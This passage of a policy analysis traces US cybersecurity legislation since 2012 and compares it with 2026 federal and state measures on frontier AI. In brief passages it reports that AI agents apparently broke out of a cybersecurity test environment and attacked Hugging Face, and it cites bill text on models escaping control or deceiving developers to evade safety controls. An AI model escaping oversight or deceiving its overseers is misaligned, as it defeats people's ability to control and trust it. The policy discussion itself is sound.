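The bill's pressure on regulators could have mattered more, because TSA already had the power to regulate pipelines. Section 103(g) would have required TSA to make the practices mandatory or explain to Congress why it had not. TSA might have given the same answer as the White House did in 2014, but its explanation would have been public, or at least open to challenge by hostile senators. TSA would also have had a finished set of pipeline practices to adopt. The July bill could therefore have led to binding pipeline rules before 2021, though it did not guarantee them.

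The February bill would have done more, but perhaps not in time. To designate Colonial's pipeline, DHS would probably have had to show that an attack could cause catastrophic economic damage, and the company could have argued that a few weeks of fuel shortages would not qualify. If the bill had become law at the end of 2012 and industry had delayed new security measures for the eight to ten years that Baker feared, they would have arrived between the end of 2020 and the end of 2022, so they might not have been in place when Colonial was attacked in May 2021.

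The February bill would have clearly given a federal department power over the security of the most important water systems, which would have settled the question of authority that defeated the EPA in 2023. The department could have imposed binding requirements on a large plant like Port Ellery's, but almost certainly not on Aliquippa's pumping station, because the station's failure would not have forced a mass evacuation or damaged the national economy.

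## Which parts of the defeated bill did Congress enact later?

Between 2014 and 2022, Congress passed much of the July bill outside Title I as separate laws, but it enacted little of Title I beyond a duty to report cyber incidents. No federal law sets minimum security standards for critical infrastructure across sectors. The outcome resembles the effect of an amendment in the Congressional Record (2012) for 30 July, which would have struck Title I from the bill.

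| Part of the July bill | Later law | What Congress enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Title I: security practices, certification, protection from punitive damages | None | Only a legal basis for NIST's voluntary standards, in a 2014 law |
| Title I: incident reports | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | A wider duty, not yet in force |
| Title II: security of federal agencies | Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014; Federal Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2015 | Most of it |
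| Title II: new DHS cyber centre | National Cybersecurity Protection Act of 2014 | A legal basis for a centre DHS already ran |
| Titles III and IV: research, education and staff | Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014; three workforce laws | Much of it |
| Title V: federal purchasing | None in 2014 or 2015 | Nothing in those years |
| Title VI: international cooperation | Part of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015 | A strategy, and talks with countries that shelter cybercriminals |
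| Title VII: information sharing | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Most of it, with changes |

### Federal agencies and their staff

Congress first enacted provisions on the security of the government's own computers. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act, passed in December 2014, gave DHS legal authority to oversee the day-to-day security of civilian agencies' systems. It also required agencies to carry out DHS directives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity Legislation in the 113th and 114th Congresses* (2017). The July bill would have given DHS similar powers. The White House had already given DHS much of this work in 2010, as the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee noted in its summary of the bill, so both texts were smaller changes than they appear.

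A second law, enacted in 2014, gave a legal basis to the National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center, which DHS already ran. The July bill would instead have merged three DHS offices into a new centre. The 2014 law also required DHS to provide security clearances to appropriate representatives. The July bill would have given faster clearances only to owners who joined the voluntary programme and met its practices.

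The Border Patrol Agent Pay Reform Act also gave DHS more freedom in hiring and paying cybersecurity staff. This was useful because Baker and several senators had doubted that the department had the skills to oversee other organizations' security. These parts of the July bill had caused little controversy, and none of them required private owners to do anything.

### The information-sharing law

In December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act as part of a large spending law. Lawyers usually call it CISA 2015, which can be confused with the agency called CISA.

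The law lets a company monitor its own networks for attacks, and another organisation's networks with written consent, even where other laws would forbid it. The company can then voluntarily share signs of an attack, and ways to stop it, with other companies and the government. The law protects a company that follows the rules from lawsuits over its monitoring and sharing, and gives it an antitrust exemption. Agencies can't use the shared information to regulate the company, except to prevent or reduce cyber threats.

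The protection does not cover the operation of defensive measures, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025). A company that disrupted a customer's service while blocking an attack could presumably still be sued. The July bill would have given such a company a complete defence if it reasonably believed in good faith that the law allowed its actions.

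Business groups did better on another point. The July bill often gave companies immunity for sharing information with each other only if they also sent it to a cybersecurity exchange, and the 2015 law dropped that condition. The bill's sponsors got the civilian channel they had wanted, with DHS as the main federal recipient, although the president may add another. Privacy groups got somewhat weaker limits on how the government uses shared data. The July bill would have let law enforcement use it only for computer crimes, imminent threats of death or serious injury, and serious threats to children. The 2015 law also lets the government use it to prevent serious economic harm.

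Overall, the law was closer to what the Republicans had offered in 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Laws Relating to Cybersecurity* (2013) described a later version of SECURE IT as having no enhanced regulatory authority and no new federal entities, which also fairly describes the sharing law.

The government shared more afterwards. DHS sent companies 12 million unclassified threat indicators and defensive measures in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017, according to WilmerHale. Those figures don't measure usefulness, because an indicator may be only an internet address that the attackers have already abandoned. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), credits the law with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted American telecommunications networks. That benefit came after the group had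 broken into the networks.

### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress set the sharing law to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. The government shut down the next day, and the law lapsed until the deal that reopened the government extended it to 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed a retroactive extension on 3 February, which ran to 30 September. In September Congress extended the law to 11 December in a stopgap funding bill.

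Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has held up a long-term renewal because he wants it to address free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House included a renewal to 2035 in its annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that on 1 November, 35 business associations, including the Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, asked Congress to keep that provision. But the Senate had not begun debating its own defence bill, because a cloture vote in July failed by 50 votes to 46 over unrelated disputes about Iran and spending.

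In early December 2026 the sharing law was therefore days from a third lapse. The law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the defence bill was unfinished and that the White House had asked for another stopgap bill, to last until 31 March. A stopgap bill could also extend the sharing law.

It is not clear how much harm a short lapse does. The autumn 2025 lapse appears to have had a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protection, and they might be less willing to do so if it disappeared for a year.

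### The duty to report incidents

In March 2022, ten months after the attack on Colonial Pipeline, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Covered organisations will have to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

This duty goes further than the one in the July bill, which would have applied only to owners of critical cyber infrastructure. CISA's proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. It would include organisations above the size limit for a small business and some smaller ones, such as hospitals. Title I of the July bill set no penalty for failing to report. CISA, however, will be able to issue subpoenas,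 and the government can enforce the duty in court, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US*.

The new duty is narrower in one respect. It applies to incidents that cause substantial harm, such as a serious disruption of operations, but not to failed attacks, which the July bill also counted.

But nobody has to report under the law yet, because the duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025, and then missed its own targets of May and September 2026. Companies had objected to the proposal's scope, cost and overlap with other reporting rules. More than 1,200 people took part in meetings about the proposal in June 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026*. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, and it was still under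 review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits*. The National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

If so, the law's requirement to report to the government will have taken nearly five years to take effect. That makes Baker's 2012 warning that an industry could delay new security measures for eight to ten years look less exaggerated, since security standards are harder to write than a reporting form.

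Incident reports can help the government warn other targets, and they may eventually supply some of the missing evidence on how well companies protect themselves. But reporting an incident doesn't oblige a company to improve its security. Port Ellery, the hypothetical water utility, would probably have to tell CISA within 72 hours that an intruder had shut down its pumps, but it could still leave the pumps connected to the office network.

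### The Solarium proposal for minimum standards

By then Congress had a detailed plan for standards. It had created the bipartisan Cyberspace Solarium Commission to work out a strategy for defending the country against major cyber attacks, and in March 2020 the commission made more than 80 recommendations. One was to identify "systemically important critical infrastructure" and require its operators to meet security standards. In return, operators would get intelligence and other government help, and those that complied would be shielded from liability if attackers hit them, according to CIO Dive.

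The draft law in the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *CSC Legislative Proposals* (2022) closely follows Title I of the February bill, often word for word. It has nearly the same thresholds for designation, and it would also require owners to meet performance standards and certify their compliance every year, with civil penalties for violations.

The commission added the loss of telecommunications and cloud computing to the kinds of economic damage that count. It also wanted DHS to tier the standards by an owner's size, resources and experience, which would have helped small utilities. The February bill let owners prove compliance with an outside assessment, but the commission's draft requires only that owners certify their own compliance. That is a weakness, because the EPA later found that many water utilities had certified work they had not done properly.

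The commission's draft also keeps two problems that Lewis and Baker had complained about in 2012, the high thresholds and the exemption for commercial technology and the services that support it. The timetable is also wrong, because DHS would have a year to issue the security regulations but 18 months to establish a procedure for choosing the infrastructure they would apply to.

The proposal was "particularly controversial among many critical infrastructure sectors", according to *After the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's Successful Run, What's Left to Do?*, a post on the Wiley law firm's website. The post does not give the sectors' reasons, but an obvious one is that owners that already had a regulator would have had to answer to DHS too. To limit duplication, the draft directed DHS to accept existing reports that covered the same subjects. But it also let DHS take an owner to court if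 the owner's usual regulator failed to act when asked.

Members of Congress disagreed about the burdens on these operators. According to PubKGroup, John Katko, the senior Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, wanted incident reporting to be voluntary, while two Democrats on the committee, Jim Langevin and Yvette Clarke, wanted it to be mandatory. In October 2021 Katko introduced a bill that would have let CISA designate the infrastructure. The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank, regretted that the bill left out both the liability protection and the certification standards. Without them, designation would have achieved little more than Obama's confidential list, and Congress did not pass the bill.

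In a 2024 memorandum, President Biden told CISA to identify the most important companies in each sector, but he set no benefits or burdens for them. Setting those benefits and burdens was still the first of the commission's recommendations for the next president and Congress in *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2024).

Since 2012, Congress has given orders to federal agencies, granted legal protection to companies that share information, and imposed a reporting duty on infrastructure owners. These measures mainly address ignorance of the threats and do little about losses to outsiders.

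### Did Congress give away its best offer?

In 2012 the sponsors combined immunity for sharing information, which business wanted, with standards that much of business opposed. Rosenzweig (2012), in *Senate Cybersecurity Bill*, objected that better information sharing "should not be contingent on regulation" and argued that Congress should proceed step by step, starting with sharing. Congress passed an information-sharing law in 2015 but has not enacted the standards.

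A supporter of standards could reply that granting immunity first made standards harder to enact, because companies then had less reason to accept obligations in exchange for it. The Solarium Commission had to offer something else, a liability shield for companies that suffered an attack. That could be a much bigger concession, because the people harmed might lose their right to compensation.

But the original offer was weak even in 2012, because companies had a good chance of getting immunity without the standards. Suppose immunity is worth $3 million a year to a company and the standards would cost it $2 million a year, so the package would leave it $1 million better off. If the company can block the package and later get immunity alone with probability *q*, opposing the package is worth $3 million times *q*. Ignoring the delay, the company does better by opposing the package if *q* is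 more than one in three. Many companies could reasonably have thought their chances were higher than that, because the House had passed a bill that covered only information sharing in April 2012.

The offer would have worked only if supporters of standards could convince businesses that they would never pass information sharing by itself. Businesses would have found that hard to believe, since those supporters also thought sharing made the country safer. Republican control of both chambers from January 2015 made it even less credible. Holding out would probably have deprived the country of better threat information for years and gained nothing in return.

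The 2015 law protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring and sharing information, but not over poor security. Congress could therefore still offer owners protection from punitive damages in exchange for meeting standards, as both versions of the 2012 bill did. The 2022 law, which requires companies to report attacks, shows that Congress could also impose a duty on business after granting immunity in 2015, though reporting an attack costs far less than rebuilding a control system to prevent one.

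Separating information sharing from security standards was therefore probably the right decision in 2015. Supporters of standards have more reason to regret what happened when the law expired, because Congress could then once again offer companies protection in return for meeting standards. The renewal in the House defence bill would add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure and require the government to be able to share threat data in real time. MeriTalk's account of the renewal mentions no security duties for the companies that would get ten more years of protection.

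## Has federal policy on frontier AI taken the same path?

By early December 2026, the federal government had two voluntary measures on frontier AI: a June executive order and a September accord with six technology companies. Congress had passed no law setting safety requirements for companies that develop frontier models. A bipartisan bill that would set such requirements was pending in the House, but its two lead sponsors had not agreed on a rewrite.

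In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised President Biden that they would test their models before releasing them. That October Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes in *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026).

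### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (the 2026 order) on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

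The other task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", with protections for trade secrets and security;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

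Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) describes this as access for 30 days before deployment. But 30 days is the maximum, and it is counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. A developer could hand over its model for a week and still follow the framework as Trump designed it.

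The order gives the government no power to delay a release, even if officials find something alarming. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had weak cyber capabilities would not qualify. Trump added that section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops agencies from using the order as authority to license AI, but Congress could still pass a licensing law.

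The rest of the order is mostly about defending computer systems. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse in which AI companies and infrastructure operators would voluntarily coordinate on finding software flaws and distributing fixes. He also told CISA to help operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Port Ellery, the hypothetical water utility, might use such a model to find weaknesses in its pump controls before an attacker did, but it would still have no duty to fix them.

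An earlier draft went further, but Trump pulled it in May amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness in AI. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes weeks of conflict inside the White House and calls the draft's 90-day testing mandatory, while other reports described it as voluntary. Like any duty in the 2013 order, a mandatory review would have needed a basis in existing law. Either way, the review period shrank from 90 days to 30.

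Lawyers disagreed about how much the final order changed. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* claims that it "exceeds any prior federal intervention in the AI industry". That is hard to accept, because Biden had ordered companies to report their safety tests and Trump only invited them to share their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* concludes the order broadly continues a federal approach of voluntary tests and partnerships. But Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says it could become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

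A company that joins may get closer help with security from defence and civilian agencies. The Congressional Research Service warns that the company may also face more probing questions about its model's design, training data and safety tests, and that federal files containing these details could attract attackers. Pipeline companies had the same worry about sending TSA their security plans.

Outsiders have had trouble judging the framework because the administration did not publish it. On 9 September, more than a month after the 60-day deadline, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Trump to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The group objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to frontier models. Classifying the benchmark has an obvious justification, since a public one might show attackers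 which models to use, but that reason applies less to the terms on which companies take part.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms at length. Each company promised to:

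- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the controls and receiving the teams' and auditors' reports.

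Of the four promises, outside assessment could matter most, because AI companies do much of their own safety testing. But the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. Until they do, two companies could pass audits that tested different things. The auditors' findings go to the board committee, and none of the promises requires the company to publish them or send them to the government.

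The accord created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The FTC could in principle bring a deception case against a company that falsely told customers it had kept its promises, but a company that quietly dropped its auditor would probably face only bad publicity. The signatories accepted that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

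### State laws and the attempts to displace them

States moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all set rules for frontier developers on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Illinois also requires independent third-party audits. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

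Some Republicans and technology companies wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws. Their first large attempt failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

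Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An executive order indeed cannot repeal them, but the administration has influenced states in other ways. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a frontier AI bill that cleared a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). On 12 February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there. Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

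### The FRONTIER Act

In early June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked many state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that this would be a "generational mistake", and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it.

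The sponsors then dropped the draft's sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and narrowed its preemption clause. On 23 July they introduced the rest as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with two more members from each party, according to Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). One of them, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, said in a release published by Rep. Trahan that an advanced AI system had "just this week" broken out of its developer's testing environment. She was apparently referring to news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

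The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier have the duties of that tier and of any tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register; report risks from internal use |
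| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously |

The operations are the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training, and 10²⁶ is a hundred trillion trillion. A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, only Congress could bring that company under the law.

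Suppose Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, has earned $400 million and spent $3 billion on AI development over three years, which puts it in the middle tier. It would have to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to deploy or use internally, and how it protects the model from theft. Each year, an outside auditor with no financial interest in Larkfield would check whether the company had substantially followed the framework. Larkfield would have to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

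This audit would test whether Larkfield followed its own rules. Those rules would have to meet minimum requirements issued by the under secretary, but the bill doesn't specify how strict the requirements would be. A licensed verifier would also judge whether Larkfield's precautions were good enough, but only if the company reached the top tier. The verifier would have access to unredacted records and would report to the company and the under secretary at least every six months.

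The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of each. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

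On one natural reading, a model passes if its benefits *B* exceed *pH*, the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm. A model with expected benefits of $20 billion would then pass despite a 10 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage, because the expected harm is $10 billion. The more useful a model is, the more danger this test allows. A verifier might also find it very hard to estimate *p* for an event that has never happened.

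**Incident reports.** A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. These incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

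The reports would be confidential, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. Both the states and the US attorney general could sue to enforce the federal rules. The maximum penalty for breaking the transparency, audit or reporting rules would be $1 million per violation for each day it continues, so a single violation that lasted a year could cost a company $365 million.

**Emergency orders.** No developer would need the government's approval to release a model. But the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill explains the procedure:

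- The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. It expires after 45 days.
- A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
- The company can ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

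A verifier who thought a model posed such a risk would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, describes it as "a visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached". The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would be protected from separate orders by several agencies, but the public would depend on one secretary's willingness to act.

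The preemption clause, Section 9(b), would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reports. States could still apply their general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Read literally, the word "new" might let laws already in force survive, but the sponsors' summary says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois.

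### Trahan's rewrite

On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of the month.

Politico reported that the rewrite would also require developers to report more incidents. New disclosure and audit rules would cover recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop further AI with little human work. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

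A floor may be hard to apply, because it can be unclear which of two laws is more protective. Fiefia's Utah bill gave large developers 15 days to report a safety incident, while the FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours. A state could combine the slower deadline with stricter audits. Unless Congress specified how to compare the two laws, a court would have to decide whether to compare them as a whole or clause by clause.

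### Other bills in Congress

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, which would make government testing compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before deployment, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

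A company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed the deadline, the company could go ahead. This rule would prevent an understaffed agency from blocking a model just by being slow, but it might also let a dangerous model through.

Senate proposals take other approaches. The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would give a legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. A director would oversee its evaluations of American and foreign systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A proposal by Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would make developers liable when their systems harm people or businesses and create a right to sue in federal court. It also includes a preemption clause.

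Few federal AI bills have become law. As of 16 June, Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

### What companies and trade groups want

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the blueprint proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

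The accord is some evidence of what the other companies would accept, since all six signatories called its controls and audits "critical" whether or not the law required them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the commitments "a significant positive step". But agreeing that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law some day is much weaker than supporting a particular bill, especially one with daily fines.

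The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, wants a single national standard. In May it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, saying it risked creating "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said at a panel on 1 December that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that what mattered was a harmonised national approach. Floor preemption would not guarantee a single standard, because each state could still add stricter rules.

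CCIA's economist estimated in 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That revenue depends on how much state laws slow adoption, and for that he used the group's own assumptions. Schruers argues more persuasively that small companies might withdraw a service from some states because they cannot afford to comply with many different laws.

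At the same panel, Butler said Congress should match the strongest protections that states had established. Fiefia was willing to let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposed a three-year freeze on state laws, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

### The November 2026 election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, taking a 56–44 majority in the Senate and at least a 259–173 majority in the House. Susan Collins, who had sponsored the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, lost her seat in Maine. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The poll does not show what kind of AI law those voters wanted, since a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use may have no opinion on safety audits.

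Even if every Democratic senator supported a bill, the new majority would need four Republicans for cloture. Trump also vowed to veto legislation from a Democratic Congress, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. He made the threat about Democratic bills in general, so he might still sign a bipartisan bill that turned the accord's promises into law.

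House Democrats had not decided who would handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select panel, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. Any bill not passed by the end of the current Congress in early January will expire, so Trahan will probably have to introduce her version as a new bill.

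## Where does the comparison with frontier AI hold, and where does it fail?

A frontier AI bill would face the same 60-vote rule as the Cybersecurity Act, and the voluntary measures now in place leave companies about as free as the NIST framework did. The politics are less similar. The president opposes mandates, several of the companies the bill would regulate say they want some binding rules, and three states have already passed laws.

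### Lessons other writers have drawn

Liu thinks voluntary AI measures can become law, as the NIST framework did for federal agencies, mainly through government purchasing. AI companies want federal contracts partly because having a federal customer helps them win other customers, so agencies could make safety standards a condition of sale. But Liu does not expect this change to happen by itself, and calls the 2026 order "a poor place to stop".

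Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a policy research organisation, were less hopeful about purchasing. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, they studied seven security regimes in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then compared four ways of getting AI developers to protect their models from theft and misuse. They rated purchasing conditions "medium" for both security and compliance, because a company could avoid them by not selling to the government, and strict terms might lead it to do so. Government-enforced standards scored highest on both measures and voluntary cooperation lowest, but enforced standards would burden industry most. The ratings are judgements, and the researchers advise choosing an approach according to how dangerous one thinks frontier AI could become.

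Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's state assembly, argues in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that voluntary promises fail because companies compete. In his example, a company that tests its model for six months sees a rival launch first after testing for three, so it cuts its own next round of testing to three months. Lieberman had made a similar argument about infrastructure owners in 2012. Bores says New York solved the problem in cybersecurity by setting minimum standards, for financial companies in 2017 and for any business holding New Yorkers' data in 2019. The attorney general has won settlements from companies that fell short, which shows that the state enforces its rules, but Bores gives no figures to show that breaches became rarer. He is more convincing when he points out that Wall Street did not move to Delaware to escape the rules.

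Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, and Afua Bruce make the bolder claim in *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber* (2025) that good rules produce innovation. Their main example is "zero trust", a design in which a network checks every request for access, even one from inside. They say engineers needed it because cloud computing, remote work and stolen passwords had made the old defences at a network's edge useless. NIST guidance and federal purchasing then encouraged its use, but neither forced private companies to adopt it, so the example supports Liu at least as well as it supports mandates.

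In *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Tews (2026) argues that industry should lead because threats change within hours. The article's evidence is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's partners used its Mythos model to find security flaws in software. The partners had asked for confidentiality, but by May 2026 Anthropic had decided that secrecy was the greater risk and let them share findings with regulators and the public. A federal agency would probably have taken longer, as Ridge would have predicted in 2012. But Anthropic gave up little by sharing those findings, so the example does not show that a company would delay a profitable model to protect outsiders. Tews also wants the government to set "minimum floors" against the worst outcomes.

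In October 2012, between the Senate's two failed votes, DHS asked a group of experts how to expand the market for cyber insurance, in the hope that insurers would require good security and reward it with lower premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, explain why this did not work. Many attacks went unreported, and attackers changed their methods, so insurers had little useful data. Inspecting a customer's network was expensive, so insurers sent questionnaires instead. A company could truthfully answer that it used a second login check and still have forgotten to enable it on an old account. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, which gave customers little reason to improve their security.

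Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to go the same way. They conclude that only rules set in advance will change companies' behaviour much, and they would start with incident reports, audits and tests. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* supports their account of cyber insurance, noting that it took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. An employee of an AI insurance company, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, leaves open whether insurers will spread good practices or just shield their customers from liability. Legally required audits and incident reports would give insurers some of the information they lack, so insurance might work better alongside regulation than in place of it.

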